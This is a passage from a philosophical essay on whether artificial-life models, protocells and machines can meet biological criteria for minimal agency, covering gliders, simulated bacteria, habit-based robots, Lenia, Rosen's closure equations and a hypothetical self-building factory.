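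A critic might also question how precarious a glider is. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, argue that autopoiesis necessarily involves intrinsic instability as well as self-production. A glider's "on" cells do need one another, because a single "on" cell with no "on" neighbours goes off at the next step. But the "off" cells around them would stay off without the glider. Collisions can disrupt a glider, but in an empty grid it travels forever without using anything up.

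In the very simple world of the Game of Life, self-maintaining patterns such as gliders arise easily by chance but usually don't last. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer (2020) filled grids of 100 by 100 cells at random and counted gliders as the grids evolved. If each cell has probability p of being on, the chance of a glider at a given location is 16p⁵(1 − p)¹⁷, because a glider has 16 possible configurations, each with 5 cells on and 17 off. This chance is highest when p is about 0.23, which gives a starting grid 1.2 gliders on average. Their surroundings destroy almost all of these immediately, but new ones form, and over a wide range of starting densities the number peaks after about 60 steps. Most grids then slowly lose their gliders over several thousand steps.

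### Swimming by metabolism

The 1974 model and the glider maintain themselves but don't regulate their interactions. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, set out to add behaviour to a minimal metabolism. Their simulated bacterium has one essential reaction:

material + fuel → catalyst + waste

The catalyst speeds up the reaction that produces it, but it also decays. If the bacterium runs short of material or fuel, the catalyst decays faster than the reaction replaces it, and the metabolism dies away.

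The bacterium either runs (swims in a straight line) or tumbles (turns in a random direction on the spot). Its chance of tumbling at each step is proportional to the amount of catalyst. A well-fed bacterium tumbles so often that it hardly moves, while a hungry one swims off. The bacteria have no sensors, but when Egbert and colleagues spread 100 of them over a square with food in one place, the bacteria gathered around it.

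The most informative experiment had two kinds of food, each in its own corner, and the simulated bacteria gathered in both corners. Halfway through, Egbert and colleagues added a chemical that stopped the bacteria from using one of the foods. The bacteria left the corner with that food, although it was still being supplied, and continued to gather in the other. A bacterium that responded only to the food's presence would have stayed and starved. This is strong evidence that in the model, movement depends on the food's effect on the metabolism.

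Other experiments showed the same dependence. The simulated bacteria moved away from a metabolic poison although they had no means of detecting poisons. When another usable food was available everywhere, they stopped gathering around the first one because they were already well fed. One food attracted only bacteria that had earlier picked up a second ingredient they needed to use it. Real bacteria show several of these patterns. *Azospirillum brasilense*, for example, isn't attracted to chemicals that resemble its food but it can't metabolize.

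The model also comes close to Di Paolo's four phases. When the catalyst declines, the bacterium tumbles less and travels further until it reaches food, where the catalyst recovers and it stops travelling. The bacterium responds to how much catalyst it has rather than measuring whether the amount is falling, but in effect it acts against the decline, so adaptivity may not need a complex mechanism.

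However, Egbert and colleagues assumed the membrane and the transport of food across it, and they chose the reaction constants by hand so that the model would display the phenomena that interested them. The metabolism steers the simulated bacterium's body but does not maintain it. Swimming uses no energy, and running is the default, so a bacterium whose catalyst had vanished completely would keep swimming.

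The modelers also supplied the connection between metabolism and movement. If they had made tumbling more likely when the catalyst was scarce, hungry simulated bacteria would have stayed where they were and well-fed ones would have left. A real bacterium could also have this connection reversed, and it would starve. But it builds its own flagella and the proteins that control them, so its metabolism maintains the connection between what it needs and what it does. In the model, that connection is a line of code that would still be there if the metabolism failed.

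A bacterium that steers only by its metabolism is also vulnerable to poisons, but Egbert later showed that a simple switch between responding to its metabolism and responding to its surroundings can combine the advantages of both.

### Habits in a robot

If norms can come from habits as well as metabolism, a builder could make a minimal agent without chemistry. In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) built a controller for a simulated robot in which repeating a pattern of behavior makes it more likely to recur, much as walking across a lawn wears a path that more people then follow.

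The controller keeps a set of "nodes". Each node records one state of the robot's sensors and motors and how that state was changing at the time. When the robot is in a similar state again, the nearby nodes push its motors to change as they did before, and also draw the robot towards states that it has often been in. Every node has a weight, w, which changes like this:

dw/dt = −1 + 10d

Here d measures how close the robot's present state is to the node, from 0 when it is far away to 1 when it is exactly there. A node that the robot never revisits loses 1 unit of weight per unit of time. A node keeps its weight only if d averages at least 0.1, so the robot has to return to it regularly. A new node has an influence of 1 on the motors, which falls to about 0.15 after 1,000 time units without a visit.

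In one experiment, an external program steered the robot towards or away from a light for the first 100 time-units, and then the nodes took over. Every 50 time-units, Egbert and Barandiaran moved the robot to a random place and gave its motors random speeds, but it went on behaving much as it had in training. It did so for longer than the nodes would have remained effective without reinforcement, so the behaviour was maintaining the nodes that produced it.

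Another experiment used no training and started with 5,000 random nodes. The robot developed repetitive behaviour that relied on regularities in how its movements affected what it sensed. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022) compared a robot that could see with one that could hear, and found that each kind of sensor led to a different set of habits. So the habits depend on the body and its surroundings as well as on the controller.

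This model is the clearest example in software of a pattern that lasts only while the system keeps performing it. The later study that counts some habits as adaptive individuals used the same model.

Egbert and Barandiaran also compare the controller to the land a river drains, which channels the water and is shaped by it. The comparison helps explain the model but also suggests an objection, because a river deepens its own bed and returns to it after a small disturbance, and we don't think a river is an agent. Unlike a river, the robot has habits that work through motors, which change what it senses next. This difference is better evidence for asymmetry than for norms. To show that a habit regulates itself, we would need evidence that the robot changes its behaviour when the habit is in danger, as the later study claims, and doesn't just return to its old pattern after a disturbance.

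The programmers also chose the decay that makes the habits precarious. If they deleted the "−1" from the equation, every habit would last indefinitely without practice. The habits do nothing for the robot itself, which has no battery in this model. If light charged a battery, the habit of avoiding light would maintain itself while the robot lost power. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (2022) develops the approach towards behaviour with goals, but it also starts from the idea that a habit is a precarious, self-sustaining structure.

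### Moving patterns found by search

In 2019 Bert Wang-Chak Chan introduced Lenia, a smooth relative of the Game of Life. Each point of a grid has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being on or off. At every step, the computer takes a weighted average, u, of the values around a point and changes the point's value in proportion to

G(u) = 2 exp(−(u − m)² / 2s²) − 1

where m is the best average for growth and s sets how far u can be from it. If m is 0.15 and s is 0.015, a point gains value only when u is between about 0.132 and 0.168. At 0.15 it grows at the maximum rate of 1, and at 0.18 it shrinks at a rate of 0.73. A pattern therefore disappears if it is too thin and also if it is too crowded, and it can persist only by keeping its own density within narrow limits.

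Chan identified more than 400 "species" of self-maintaining pattern in 18 families. Many of them glide or rotate, and they look much like microscopic animals. He found many of the species by choosing among variations that a program produced.

Gautier Hamon, Mayalen Etcheverry and colleagues automated the search in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024), using machine learning to find rules and starting patterns that produce a compact shape able to travel. They gradually made the task harder by placing targets further away and adding obstacles. The resulting patterns bent when they hit an obstacle, recovered their shape and kept moving. They also coped with obstacles and disturbances that hadn't occurred during the search. Hamon and colleagues describe this behaviour as a primitive form of sensorimotor agency.

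Organizational theorists hold that norms depend on how a system works now, not on how it came about, so they can't deny that the pattern has norms on the grounds that researchers decided what to search for. Once the search is over, the pattern holds itself together without further help. It may regulate its encounters with obstacles, or it may merely have a shape that happens to recover, as a rubber ball does. Unlike the ball, the pattern has to produce its shape continually, so recovering from a collision is part of continuing to exist. This gives it a better claim to normativity than a glider has, since its reactions do tend to preserve it. It is less clear that the pattern modulates anything, because its change of direction may simply be an effect of the collision.

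Lenia also lets patterns grow without drawing on any resource, because a cell's value rises wherever the average of the cells around it is in the right range. Flow-Lenia, which Erwan Plantec and colleagues introduced in 2022, moves "matter" around but keeps the total constant, so a pattern can grow only by taking matter from its surroundings. It also lets each pattern carry its own version of the rules, so different kinds of pattern can compete on one grid.

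In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2024) used an AI model trained on pictures and text to search several kinds of simulation, including Lenia, for ones whose images matched a written description or kept showing something new. This is an efficient way to find patterns that look alive to people. But closure isn't visible in a picture, so the method could rank a convincing animation above a dull-looking pattern that maintained itself.

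These patterns are harder to analyse than to find. Beer and colleagues could list a glider's processes because the Game of Life has separate cells and steps. In the smooth version, the processes form a continuum, and Beer and colleagues say it isn't yet clear what should replace the network of dependencies. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, addresses this problem with a theory of autopoiesis for both cellular automata and Euclidean automata, which have continuous space. For now, claims that a Lenia pattern is an individual rest mostly on observing its behaviour.

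### Programs that begin to copy themselves

In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues began by filling a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each. In their programming language, 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, such as "copy this byte" or "go back to the start of the loop", so a random string contains two or three instructions on average and usually does very little.

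The computer repeatedly picked two strings, joined them end to end, ran the result as a program, and separated them again. Because the program and its data were stored in the same place, a running string could rewrite itself or its partner. Although nothing rewarded copying, in about 40% of the runs a string that copied itself onto its partner appeared within 16,000 rounds, and its copies quickly took over the memory. Self-copying strings also appeared when the researchers switched off random mutations, so the programs' own rewriting was enough to produce them. In a programming language with only one kind of instruction, the researchers could write a self-copying program by hand but never saw one arise.

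This is a remarkable result about the origin of replication, but it has limited bearing on agency. A string of bytes doesn't decay when it does nothing, and a program that copies itself isn't maintaining itself. The copies don't need one another either, since the rest can still copy if one is deleted. With mutations switched on, the population does repair itself in a sense, because good copies overwrite damaged ones. But the strings have no influence over which partner they meet or when they run, because the experimenters' program controls both.

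Replicators can evolve, whereas a glider maintains itself but has no offspring that could inherit an improvement. If replicators competed for long enough, they might evolve ways of protecting themselves, so replication could lead to agency without itself being agency.

### Droplets and protocells

Chemists don't need to program decay, because real molecules break down on their own. In 2007, Martin Hanczyc, Takashi Ikegami and colleagues made oil droplets that propel themselves through water. The oil contained a fuel, oleic anhydride, which reacts with alkaline water at the droplet's surface to produce a soap-like substance. If slightly more of this substance forms on one side, the surface tension becomes uneven and sets up a flow inside the droplet. The flow moves the droplet and brings fresh fuel to the surface, which keeps the reaction going. The droplet also tends to move away from its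 waste, towards water where the reaction can continue. In 2010, István Lagzi and colleagues used differences in acidity to guide similar droplets through a small maze.

A droplet's movement therefore helps sustain the process that moves it, much as a hurricane's winds do. But the droplet makes neither its oil nor its fuel. When the fuel runs out, the drop of oil remains intact and a chemist could refuel it, so it is more like a robot with a flat battery than a starved cell.

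Vesicles, tiny bubbles with a membrane like a cell's, are the chemical counterpart of the 1974 model. In 2001, Pier Luigi Luisi's group prepared vesicles in which one reaction produced membrane molecules while another destroyed them. The vesicles grew when production was faster, disappeared when destruction was faster, and stayed roughly constant when the rates matched, even as their molecules were replaced. However, the chemists matched the rates, and the vesicles would not have restored the balance if conditions had changed.

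Two results from 2025 add abilities that these vesicles lacked. Juan Pérez-Mercader's group at Harvard mixed simple non-biological molecules in water under green light. The molecules joined into longer ones that assembled into vesicles, and these released material that formed new vesicles. In *The minimal chemotactic cell*, Bárbara Borges Fernandes, Giuseppe Battaglia and colleagues made vesicles that need only a membrane, an enzyme and a pore to move towards glucose or urea. The enzyme breaks down the substrate inside the vesicle, and the pores let the substrate in and the products out. This creates a difference along the membrane that moves the vesicle. Vesicles without pores drifted away from the substrate, and adding more pores reversed their direction.

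Like the bacterium in the 2009 table, these last vesicles climb a gradient. But they don't use what they break down to make more membrane, enzyme or pores. The experimenters fixed the number of pores, and the vesicles would climb the gradient even if the reaction harmed them. Classifying them in that table by behaviour alone would therefore give the wrong answer.

In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues were optimistic that "we can synthesize, simulate and analyze complete, although minimal, proto-organisms". Seventeen years later, López-Díaz and Gershenson write that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch. The closest attempt is a bacterium with a synthetic genome of only 473 genes, which the J. Craig Venter Institute announced in 2016. It is alive and presumably meets all three conditions, but the researchers had to put the genome into an existing cell, whose membrane and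 ribosomes started it working.

### Scoring the systems

The table treats simulated processes as able to meet the conditions, though whether they can is a separate dispute. For normativity, it uses the stronger reading, which requires a system to regulate its interactions by its own norm and not just benefit from them.

| System | What it produces itself | What the builder supplies | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
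|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 model, corrected | Links and membrane | Catalyst, substrate and the rule against early bonding | Partly | No | No |
| Glider | Its next configuration | The rules of the grid | Yes, though it never runs down | Doubtful | No |
| Simulated bacterium | Its catalyst | Membrane, swimming, and the connection between catalyst and tumbling | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Robot's habits | The behaviour, and the nodes that produce it | Body, and the rules for decay and reinforcement | Partly | Yes | Doubtful |
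| Lenia pattern found by search | Its shape, continually | The rules and the aim of the search | Probably | Doubtful | Partly |
| Self-copying program | Copies | Memory, language and choice of partners | No | No | No |
| Oil droplet | Surface film and internal flow | Oil and fuel | No | Partly | Doubtful |
| Vesicles with balanced reactions | Membrane molecules | Reactants and matching rates | Partly | No | No |
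| Harvard vesicles | Membrane molecules and new vesicles | Starting chemicals and light | Partly | No | No |
| Gradient-climbing vesicle | Only the reaction that moves it | Membrane, enzyme and pores | No | No | No |

Many of these entries are judgement calls. The droplet is rated "partly" for asymmetry because its own reaction changes the surface tension that governs its movement through the water, but someone who excludes hurricanes would probably exclude the droplet too. A reader who requires closure of constraints, as Montévil and Mossio do, could change several "partly" entries to "no".

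The simulated bacterium has the best overall score. It falls short because its metabolism doesn't produce the membrane, the means of swimming or the connection between the two. A programmer could in principle fix this by putting its reaction inside a membrane like Ono and Ikegami's and making the metabolism build and repair the parts that move the cell. Each of these pieces exists in some model, but combining them would be difficult because every new part would have to be made at the right rate. Still, nothing in the definition suggests it is impossible in software. Chemists are missing more of the pieces, since none of the vesicles described here makes its own enzymes or pores.

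The scores depend very little on size or intelligence. A glider consists of 22 cells and scores higher on individuality than a language model with hundreds of billions of weights. A language model in a scaffold, however, can change its interactions in far more ways than any system in the table. Making a language model more capable would therefore do little to help it meet the conditions. Engineers would instead have to make the processes that run it depend on what it does, as the robot's nodes depend on its habits.

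## Whether the criteria exclude machines in principle

No trained AI system or artificial-life model described so far clearly meets all three conditions. Perhaps engineers haven't yet built the right kind of machine, or perhaps nobody could. Writers in the biological tradition have made claims of three different strengths:

1. Present AI systems fail the conditions.
2. Every digital computer must fail them, whatever program it runs.
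3. Anything that isn't alive must fail them.

If only living things can be agents, then computers can't be agents (assuming they aren't alive), and neither can AI systems that run on them. This requirement wouldn't rule out every artificial agent, though, since chemists might one day make a living cell from scratch. The failure of present systems to meet the criteria doesn't show that every future computer will fail, and a proof that no computer can meet them wouldn't rule out a machine made of self-repairing chemicals.

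### Who claims what

The claim about present systems is the least controversial. *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020) quotes the view that autonomous agency requires both organizational closure and a goal that the system embodies, and that "so far only organisms demonstrate both". López-Díaz and Gershenson think that if organisms are machines, they are machines of a kind that people can't yet build. They call this "an empirical and design claim" and say it doesn't make such a machine impossible.

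Robert Rosen ruled out computers in principle, arguing that no computer program could model the organization that makes a thing alive. The enactivist Evan Thompson comes close to doing the same. He contrasts a living cell, which determines its own behaviour, with a bank machine, which people control from outside, and he classes traditional computational systems with the bank machine. But Villalobos and Dewhurst write in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems* (2017) that, as far as they know, enactivists have never explicitly denied that a computational system could be autonomous.

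Soto and Sonnenschein come closest to the claim about life. They hold that only cells can express minimal agency and that agency is "inevitably inseparable" from its natural material. Their argument, if it worked, would show that machines can't develop minimal agency, but they conclude only that machines are unlikely to. Barandiaran and colleagues reject the claim about life because their definition of agency isn't tied to metabolism. They don't make the claim about computers.

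### Programs and the chips that run them

Soto and Sonnenschein argue that an AI system could not maintain itself, reproduce or generate its own hardware, which people design. This is true of present systems, since no program builds the chips it runs on.

However, DNA can't build a cell by itself either, because it needs ribosomes and other machinery to read it. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe the cell as having "semantic closure", which means that the genome helps to build the machinery that reads it, and that machinery maintains the genome. Cells and computers therefore both have a division between instructions and the machinery that reads them, but a computer's program doesn't help to build that machinery.

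A program could help to build its reader if it controlled robots that made and replaced computer chips. The agent would then be the whole system of program, chips and robots. The argument therefore gives a good reason not to treat a program by itself as an agent, but it doesn't show that a system containing a computer can't be one.

### Material and history

Soto and Sonnenschein also base an argument on the materials organisms are made of, citing a 2016 paper by Soto and the mathematician Giuseppe Longo. A hammer can be made of many different materials, but they say an organism's functions are inseparable from the DNA, proteins and membranes it consists of, so the distinction between software and hardware doesn't apply to it. They infer that agency is inseparable from those materials too.

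The material a system is made of affects whether it can meet the criteria. A cell membrane forms because its molecules line up by themselves in water, which most molecules don't do. Precariousness also depends on the material, so a machine whose parts hardly ever wore out would fail clause 1(a) of the 2009 definition.

But an organism can need suitable material without needing one particular material. Bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) build their membranes from chemically different lipids, and both kinds of membrane hold a cell together. Soto and Sonnenschein themselves mention icefish, which have no red blood cells and instead carry oxygen dissolved in their blood plasma. These examples all come from carbon-based life, so they don't prove that silicon or steel would work. But they mean that Soto and Sonnenschein need a further reason for limiting agency to the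 materials that evolution happened to use.

López-Díaz and Gershenson call organizational closure "substrate-neutral". They would count a synthetic, non-living system as an agent if it regenerated its own constraints, had norms that came from its own viability, and measured and controlled its surroundings in an anticipatory way. They don't mean that any material will do, because in their view a diagram of closure is only a hypothesis about the roles of a system's parts, and experiments have to show whether the actual parts fill those roles.

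Soto and Sonnenschein's other requirement is historicity. An organism comes only from an earlier organism, whereas a flame can appear spontaneously. If descent from an organism were strictly necessary, there could never have been a first organism, and so there would be none now. A defender could reply that life emerged so gradually that no particular thing was the first organism. But then things that weren't organisms gradually became organisms, and it is unclear why machines couldn't do the same.

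They connect history with another difference between physics and biology. A physicist can specify all the possible states of a system in advance, but evolution creates new possibilities, as when the swim bladder of fish gave bacteria a new place to live. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is an agent even if it never does anything that bacteria haven't done before, so the fact that a memory of *n* bits has exactly 2ⁿ possible states doesn't by itself exclude computers from agency. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat the creation of new possibilities as a requirement for open-endedness and not for agency.

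### Rosen's equations

Rosen's argument is the only one of the four presented as a mathematical proof. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) explain its starting point in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*. If b = f(a), then a and f are both answers to the question "why b?" Rosen called a the material cause of b and f the efficient cause. When an enzyme breaks down sugar, for example, the sugar is the material cause of the products and the enzyme is the efficient cause.

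In physics, Rosen thought, the question "why f?" has no answer except that f is a law of nature. In biology it has an answer inside the organism, because the organism makes its own enzymes. He expressed this in three equations:

B = f(A) (metabolism)
f = Φ(B) (repair)
Φ = B(f) (replication)

A is the material and energy that come from outside. f stands for the enzymes, membrane and other features of the cell that turn A into B, the cell's network of biochemical products. Because f wears out, a repair function Φ must remake it from B. Something must then make Φ, something else must make that, and so on without end. Rosen avoided this regress by having B, which the system already produces, make Φ. Each of the three functions is then a product of the system. He called this closure to efficient causation, and it closely resembles the closure of constraints.

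The last equation works only if no two repair functions turn B into the same f. Otherwise, B and f together wouldn't determine which repair function to make. *Closing the Loop* (2024) describes a later version of the theory, by the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, that doesn't need such a condition.

According to Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, it is uncontroversial that an organism must generate its own catalysts, but there is controversy over Rosen's corollary that an organism is not a mechanism and that no computer can simulate it.

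### Can a program satisfy the equations?

The equations are circular, since f depends on Φ, Φ depends on B, and B depends on f. Because a program works step by step, it may seem that it couldn't compute any of the three first. *Closing the Loop* reports a similar argument by Johannes Jaeger and colleagues (2024), who say that algorithms can't fully capture such cycles because the cycles are impredicative. An impredicative definition defines something by referring to a whole that already includes it.

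Circular equations can have ordinary solutions, however. The equation x = 1 + x/2 defines x in terms of itself, and its solution is 2. To do the same for functions, Mossio and colleagues use the lambda calculus, a formal language in which the same expression can be a function, an input or a result. It can express everything that a computer can compute. It also contains an operator, Y, such that for any expression M

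YM = M(YM)

so every equation of the form f = M(f) has a solution, namely YM. Rosen's three equations combine into one of this form:

f = ((f(A))(f))(f(A))

The solution that Y provides may expand forever when a computer tries to evaluate it. But Rosen's equations also have a very short solution that doesn't:

- B takes any input x and gives back a function that always returns x.
- f always returns B.
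- Φ always returns f.

Then f(A) is B and Φ(B) is f, as the first two equations require. B(f) is Φ, the function that always returns f. The definition of B mentions neither f nor Φ, so a program can define B, then f, then Φ, in three lines.

So circularity alone doesn't make the equations uncomputable. The example also shows how little the equations require, because this program ignores its "food" and clearly isn't alive. A defender of Rosen could object that he meant only functions that real chemistry could carry out. That restriction is reasonable, but the defender would then have to show that chemistry, rather than the circularity, makes the equations uncomputable.

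Researchers haven't settled whether Rosen's full proof is sound. Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho argued that it was flawed, A. H. Louie replied that their criticism was wrong and irrelevant, and in 2009 Mossio and colleagues called the proof's status "uncertain and controversial". The answer also matters for artificial life. Letelier and colleagues argued in 2003 that self-producing systems inherit Rosen's result, which would mean that none of the computer models of autopoiesis properly simulates it. But *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure*, by Cornish-Bowden, Piedrafita Fernández and colleagues, reports a computer implementation of a simple system of Rosen's type.

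Part of the disagreement comes from Rosen's distinction between a model and a simulation. To model an organism in his sense, a formal system must have efficient causes that correspond to the organism's. A Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, has only one efficient cause, its read-write head. In a simulation, f, Φ and B are only symbols that the head reads and writes. Mossio and colleagues agree with Rosen that "life itself" isn't computable in the modelling sense, because nobody has built a Turing machine that produces its own head. They claim only that a program can simulate closure, by setting up structures that construct and maintain one another under its rules. They also suspect that closure leaves out some properties of life, which might be harder to compute.

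Both sides therefore accept only Rosen's earlier point that a program doesn't build its reader. Even if his whole proof were sound, it would limit only what programs can represent. A machine that physically rebuilt its own parts, including its computer, would have many efficient causes and wouldn't need to be a model of anything.

### A simulated metabolism

A simulated metabolism doesn't metabolize anything. The simulated cell's "food" is a number, and the computer draws electricity whether the cell thrives or starves. But a simulated calculation is a real calculation, so whether a simulated agent would be a real agent depends on whether agency is more like metabolism or calculation.

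If agency depends only on how processes support one another, as the 2009 definition implies, then processes inside a computer could qualify. But we would have to examine what physically happens in the computer and ignore the names the programmer gave the variables. In a simulated bacterium, the amount of catalyst falls because the program keeps subtracting from a number. If the program stopped, the number would stay the same. The main memory of most computers does hold each bit in a precarious form, as a small electric charge that leaks away. But the hardware restores the charge many times a second whatever it represents, and the simulated metabolism does nothing to help.

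One could reply that the program's rules are the simulated world's laws of nature, and that under those laws the catalyst really does run down. Barandiaran and colleagues give this some support, since they want their definition to apply to simulation models too, although they usually call the results "models of agency". They also define agency relative to a particular coupling, so a simulated bacterium might be an agent in relation to its simulated food but not in relation to the room where the computer stands. An AI system that sends emails or operates machinery acts in our world, so to be an agent here, it would have to keep itself going through its actions here.

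### Computers with enactive autonomy

Villalobos and Dewhurst defend computers more directly, arguing that a physical Turing machine can pass two tests that enactivists use to show that a nervous system is autonomous. To pass, a system must form a closed loop and determine for itself what affects it and how.

They explain the closed loop with a thermostat. If the sensor is in one house and the heater in another, the sensor affects the heater but the heater never affects the sensor. If both are in the same house, the heater warms the air, which affects the sensor and closes the loop. Similarly, a machine that read from one tape and wrote on another would be open, but an ordinary Turing machine uses one tape, so what it writes can affect what it reads later. The Turing machine also passes the second test, because the effect of a symbol depends on how the machine works. The symbol "0" may cause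 one machine to erase it and another to leave it alone.

This shows that computers pass the two tests, but so does a household thermostat. Villalobos and Dewhurst base the second test on the work of Humberto Maturana, who held that the structure of every physical system, living or not, determines how it reacts. In their example, a phone responds to the light touch of a finger, but a marble table doesn't. The two tests therefore exclude very little, and later enactivists also require precariousness. Villalobos and Dewhurst suggest only briefly that someone could design a precarious Turing machine.

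One way to do it might be to turn off the hardware that restores the charges in a computer's memory and give that job to a program stored in the same memory. Reading a row of this memory restores its charges, so the program could preserve itself by reading every row often enough. If it stopped, its instructions would soon fade and it couldn't start again.

This program would physically keep itself in existence on an ordinary digital computer. Like the summary that contained the instruction to copy itself, it would still be a poor candidate for an individual because it would maintain so little; the processor, power supply and memory chips don't depend on it. Running on a computer would not in itself rule it out.

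### What a qualifying machine would have to do

Suppose an automated factory in a desert makes all its own solar panels, robots and computer chips from sand and scrap metal. It has 100 panels, and a tenth of its panels fail each year, so it has to make 10 a year to keep the number steady. It needs at least 90 panels to power its machines. If it made only 8 panels a year, it would drop below 90 in the seventh year, and then the robots, chips and remaining panels would wear out with nothing to replace them. To prevent this, its computer tracks the number of panels and moves robots from other work to making panels when the number starts to fall.

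The factory would plausibly meet all three conditions. Its panels, robots and chips keep one another going, and it changes how it uses its surroundings according to a standard of its own. A programmer could give the computer a target of 95 panels or 50, but the limit of 90 comes from how much power the machines need. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent must benefit or suffer from its actions in a way that affects its continued activity, and the factory does. It would probably also meet what López-Díaz and Gershenson require, because it acts before it reaches the limit.

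No factory like this exists. Today's chip factories depend on a huge number of outside suppliers, most of them run by people. But this is an engineering obstacle. Soto and Sonnenschein would presumably still deny that the desert factory is an agent, because it has the wrong materials and no ancestors. They would then have to explain what a bacterium can do now that the factory can't.

Tomczyk suggests that if anyone ever creates an artificial autonomous system, it will be functionally indistinguishable from a living organism but not alive in the biological sense. She states this without qualification in her abstract but calls it only likely in her conclusion. She has little evidence for it, because she sets wholly artificial systems aside and all her own examples include people. They show at most that an agent as a whole needn't be an organism, not that it could have no living parts.

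"Functionally indistinguishable" is also too strong a requirement. The definition only requires the desert factory to resemble an organism in how its parts maintain one another and in how it regulates its interactions with its surroundings. The factory doesn't digest food or divide in two, but the definition doesn't require either.

Whether such a factory would be alive depends on what "alive" means. If it means being made of cells that descend from other cells, the factory isn't alive, and the claim that only living things can be agents must be supported by the arguments from material and history. If it means self-producing, as Maturana and Varela held, the factory might well be alive. That claim would then exclude no machine that met the conditions, because any such machine would count as living.

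## Whether the criteria describe agency or stipulate it

Suppose somebody built the automated desert factory, and everybody agreed about how its panels, robots and chips kept one another going. Barandiaran and colleagues could still call it an agent, and Soto and Sonnenschein could still refuse to. To decide who was right, we would need to know what a definition of "agent" is supposed to get right. The 2009 definition could be any of these:

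- **An analysis** of what "agent" already means, as "a female fox" is an analysis of "vixen". The way competent speakers use the word is the test.
- **A hypothesis** about a real kind of thing, as "water is H₂O" was. Experiments are the test, and they can overrule usage, as they did when biologists stopped classing whales as fish.
- **A stipulation**, as when a law defines an adult as anyone aged 18 or over. It can be useful or useless, but it can't be false.

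Most people in AI would call a program that books flights an agent. If the definition is an analysis of what people mean by "agent", this usage is a counterexample. If it is a hypothesis about what agents are, those people may be mistaken, as people once were in thinking that whales were fish. If it is a stipulation, how they use the word doesn't matter.

### What the 2009 paper claims

Barandiaran and colleagues at first seem to be analyzing the existing concept of agency. They want to capture what scientists and ordinary speakers mean by "agent", and they argue for the three conditions from how words such as "action" are commonly used. They also say they find it very difficult to conceive of a system that meets all three conditions and isn't an agent.

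But they call the definition a proposal that they may have to revise after testing its consequences, whereas no experiment would lead anyone to revise the definition of "vixen". They also don't expect their definition "to fit all potential legitimate uses of the term", so they prefer to call it a definition of minimal agency.

These remarks are consistent if the definition is what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication, a precise concept that replaces a vague one. An explication should stay reasonably close to ordinary usage, but can depart from it if the new concept is more useful in science. So the definition needs evidence that it is useful in this way.

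The 2009 definition fails as a pure analysis because "agent" has no single established meaning. In *Concepts of Agency*, Moss (2024) describes a range of concepts set out by the philosopher Samir Okasha. The least demanding covers any source of action whose motive force is internal, which seems to include a Parkinson's tremor. The most demanding requires a prior mental intention, which excludes bacteria. The 2009 definition belongs with the concepts in between, which require some kind of norm.

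James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, favors a demanding concept of agency. He argues in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* that "agency" gets its meaning from the way people talk about one another's beliefs, intentions and deliberations. On this view, a bacterium could meet all three conditions without being an agent. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, accepts that the ordinary notion may be psychological but treats biological agency as a theoretical construct. This seems the better approach, but it requires showing what the construct explains.

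### The regress of observers

The main philosophical argument that the criteria describe something real is a regress argument. It is based on Jonas's contrast between the identity people give an artefact and the identity a living thing has of its own. If every agent needed an observer to pick it out, each observer would need another observer, without end. So at least one agent must be an individual without any observer's help.

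Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that anything must define its own identity to be an agent, but their argument shows only that some agents must do so. A banknote is money only because people treat it as money. Those people can't all owe their existence to being treated as people, so something here must exist independently of how anyone treats it, but the banknote is still money. Similarly, a robot might owe its identity to the people who built it and still be an agent.

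The argument also doesn't show that something needs closure to be an individual. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an observer has to decide what belongs to a clock or a planetary system, but they don't say this about atomic nuclei, which they also mention. A carbon nucleus has six protons whoever counts them, and it does nothing to maintain itself. A nucleus can't observe anything, so it can't stop the regress, but it shows that something without closure can be an individual independently of observers.

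Perhaps two observers could pick each other out as individuals, which would replace the endless series with a circle. A plausible objection is that an observer has to be an individual before it can observe anything. But enactivists can't object to the circle just because it is circular, since the reactions in a cell also depend on one another.

The regress argument is effective against the view that all individuals are just convenient ways of grouping things, but it gives much less support to the claim that a robot can't be an agent because people decided what counts as part of it.

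### Theories that agree

Another argument for realism is that several theorists arrived at closure from different starting points. Robert Rosen published his first account in 1958, and Gánti, Kauffman, and Maturana and Varela published theirs in the early 1970s. Each described a network whose parts produce one another.

Agreement of this kind can be strong evidence. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared many estimates of the number of molecules in a sample of matter, based on phenomena as different as radioactivity and the blue of the sky. The estimates roughly agreed, which persuaded most remaining sceptics that molecules exist.

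The closure theorists, however, were all trying to explain the living cell. If ten people studied only birds and all concluded that flying animals have feathers, their agreement wouldn't show that bats can't fly. The closure theorists also disagreed about important details. Gánti required molecules that carry information, and Maturana and Varela required a boundary, while Rosen's equations and Kauffman's networks require neither.

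More importantly, these were theories of life, not agency. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that later chemical models by Kauffman and others deal with how to build an individual and leave out how it interacts with its surroundings. Two groups did trace agency to autonomy in 2000, but their papers appeared in the same issue of the same journal, so it is hard to call them independent discoveries. The convergence is good evidence that closure is important to life, but weak evidence that agency requires it.

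### Where the machines drop out

Barandiaran and colleagues argue for their three conditions before they turn to living things. Their conditions exclude much of what happens to living things, such as the kitten being warmed, and they allow for agents that aren't alive. So it isn't quite fair to them to object that enactivists chose the bacterium as their model agent, described how it works, and then announced that machines don't work that way.

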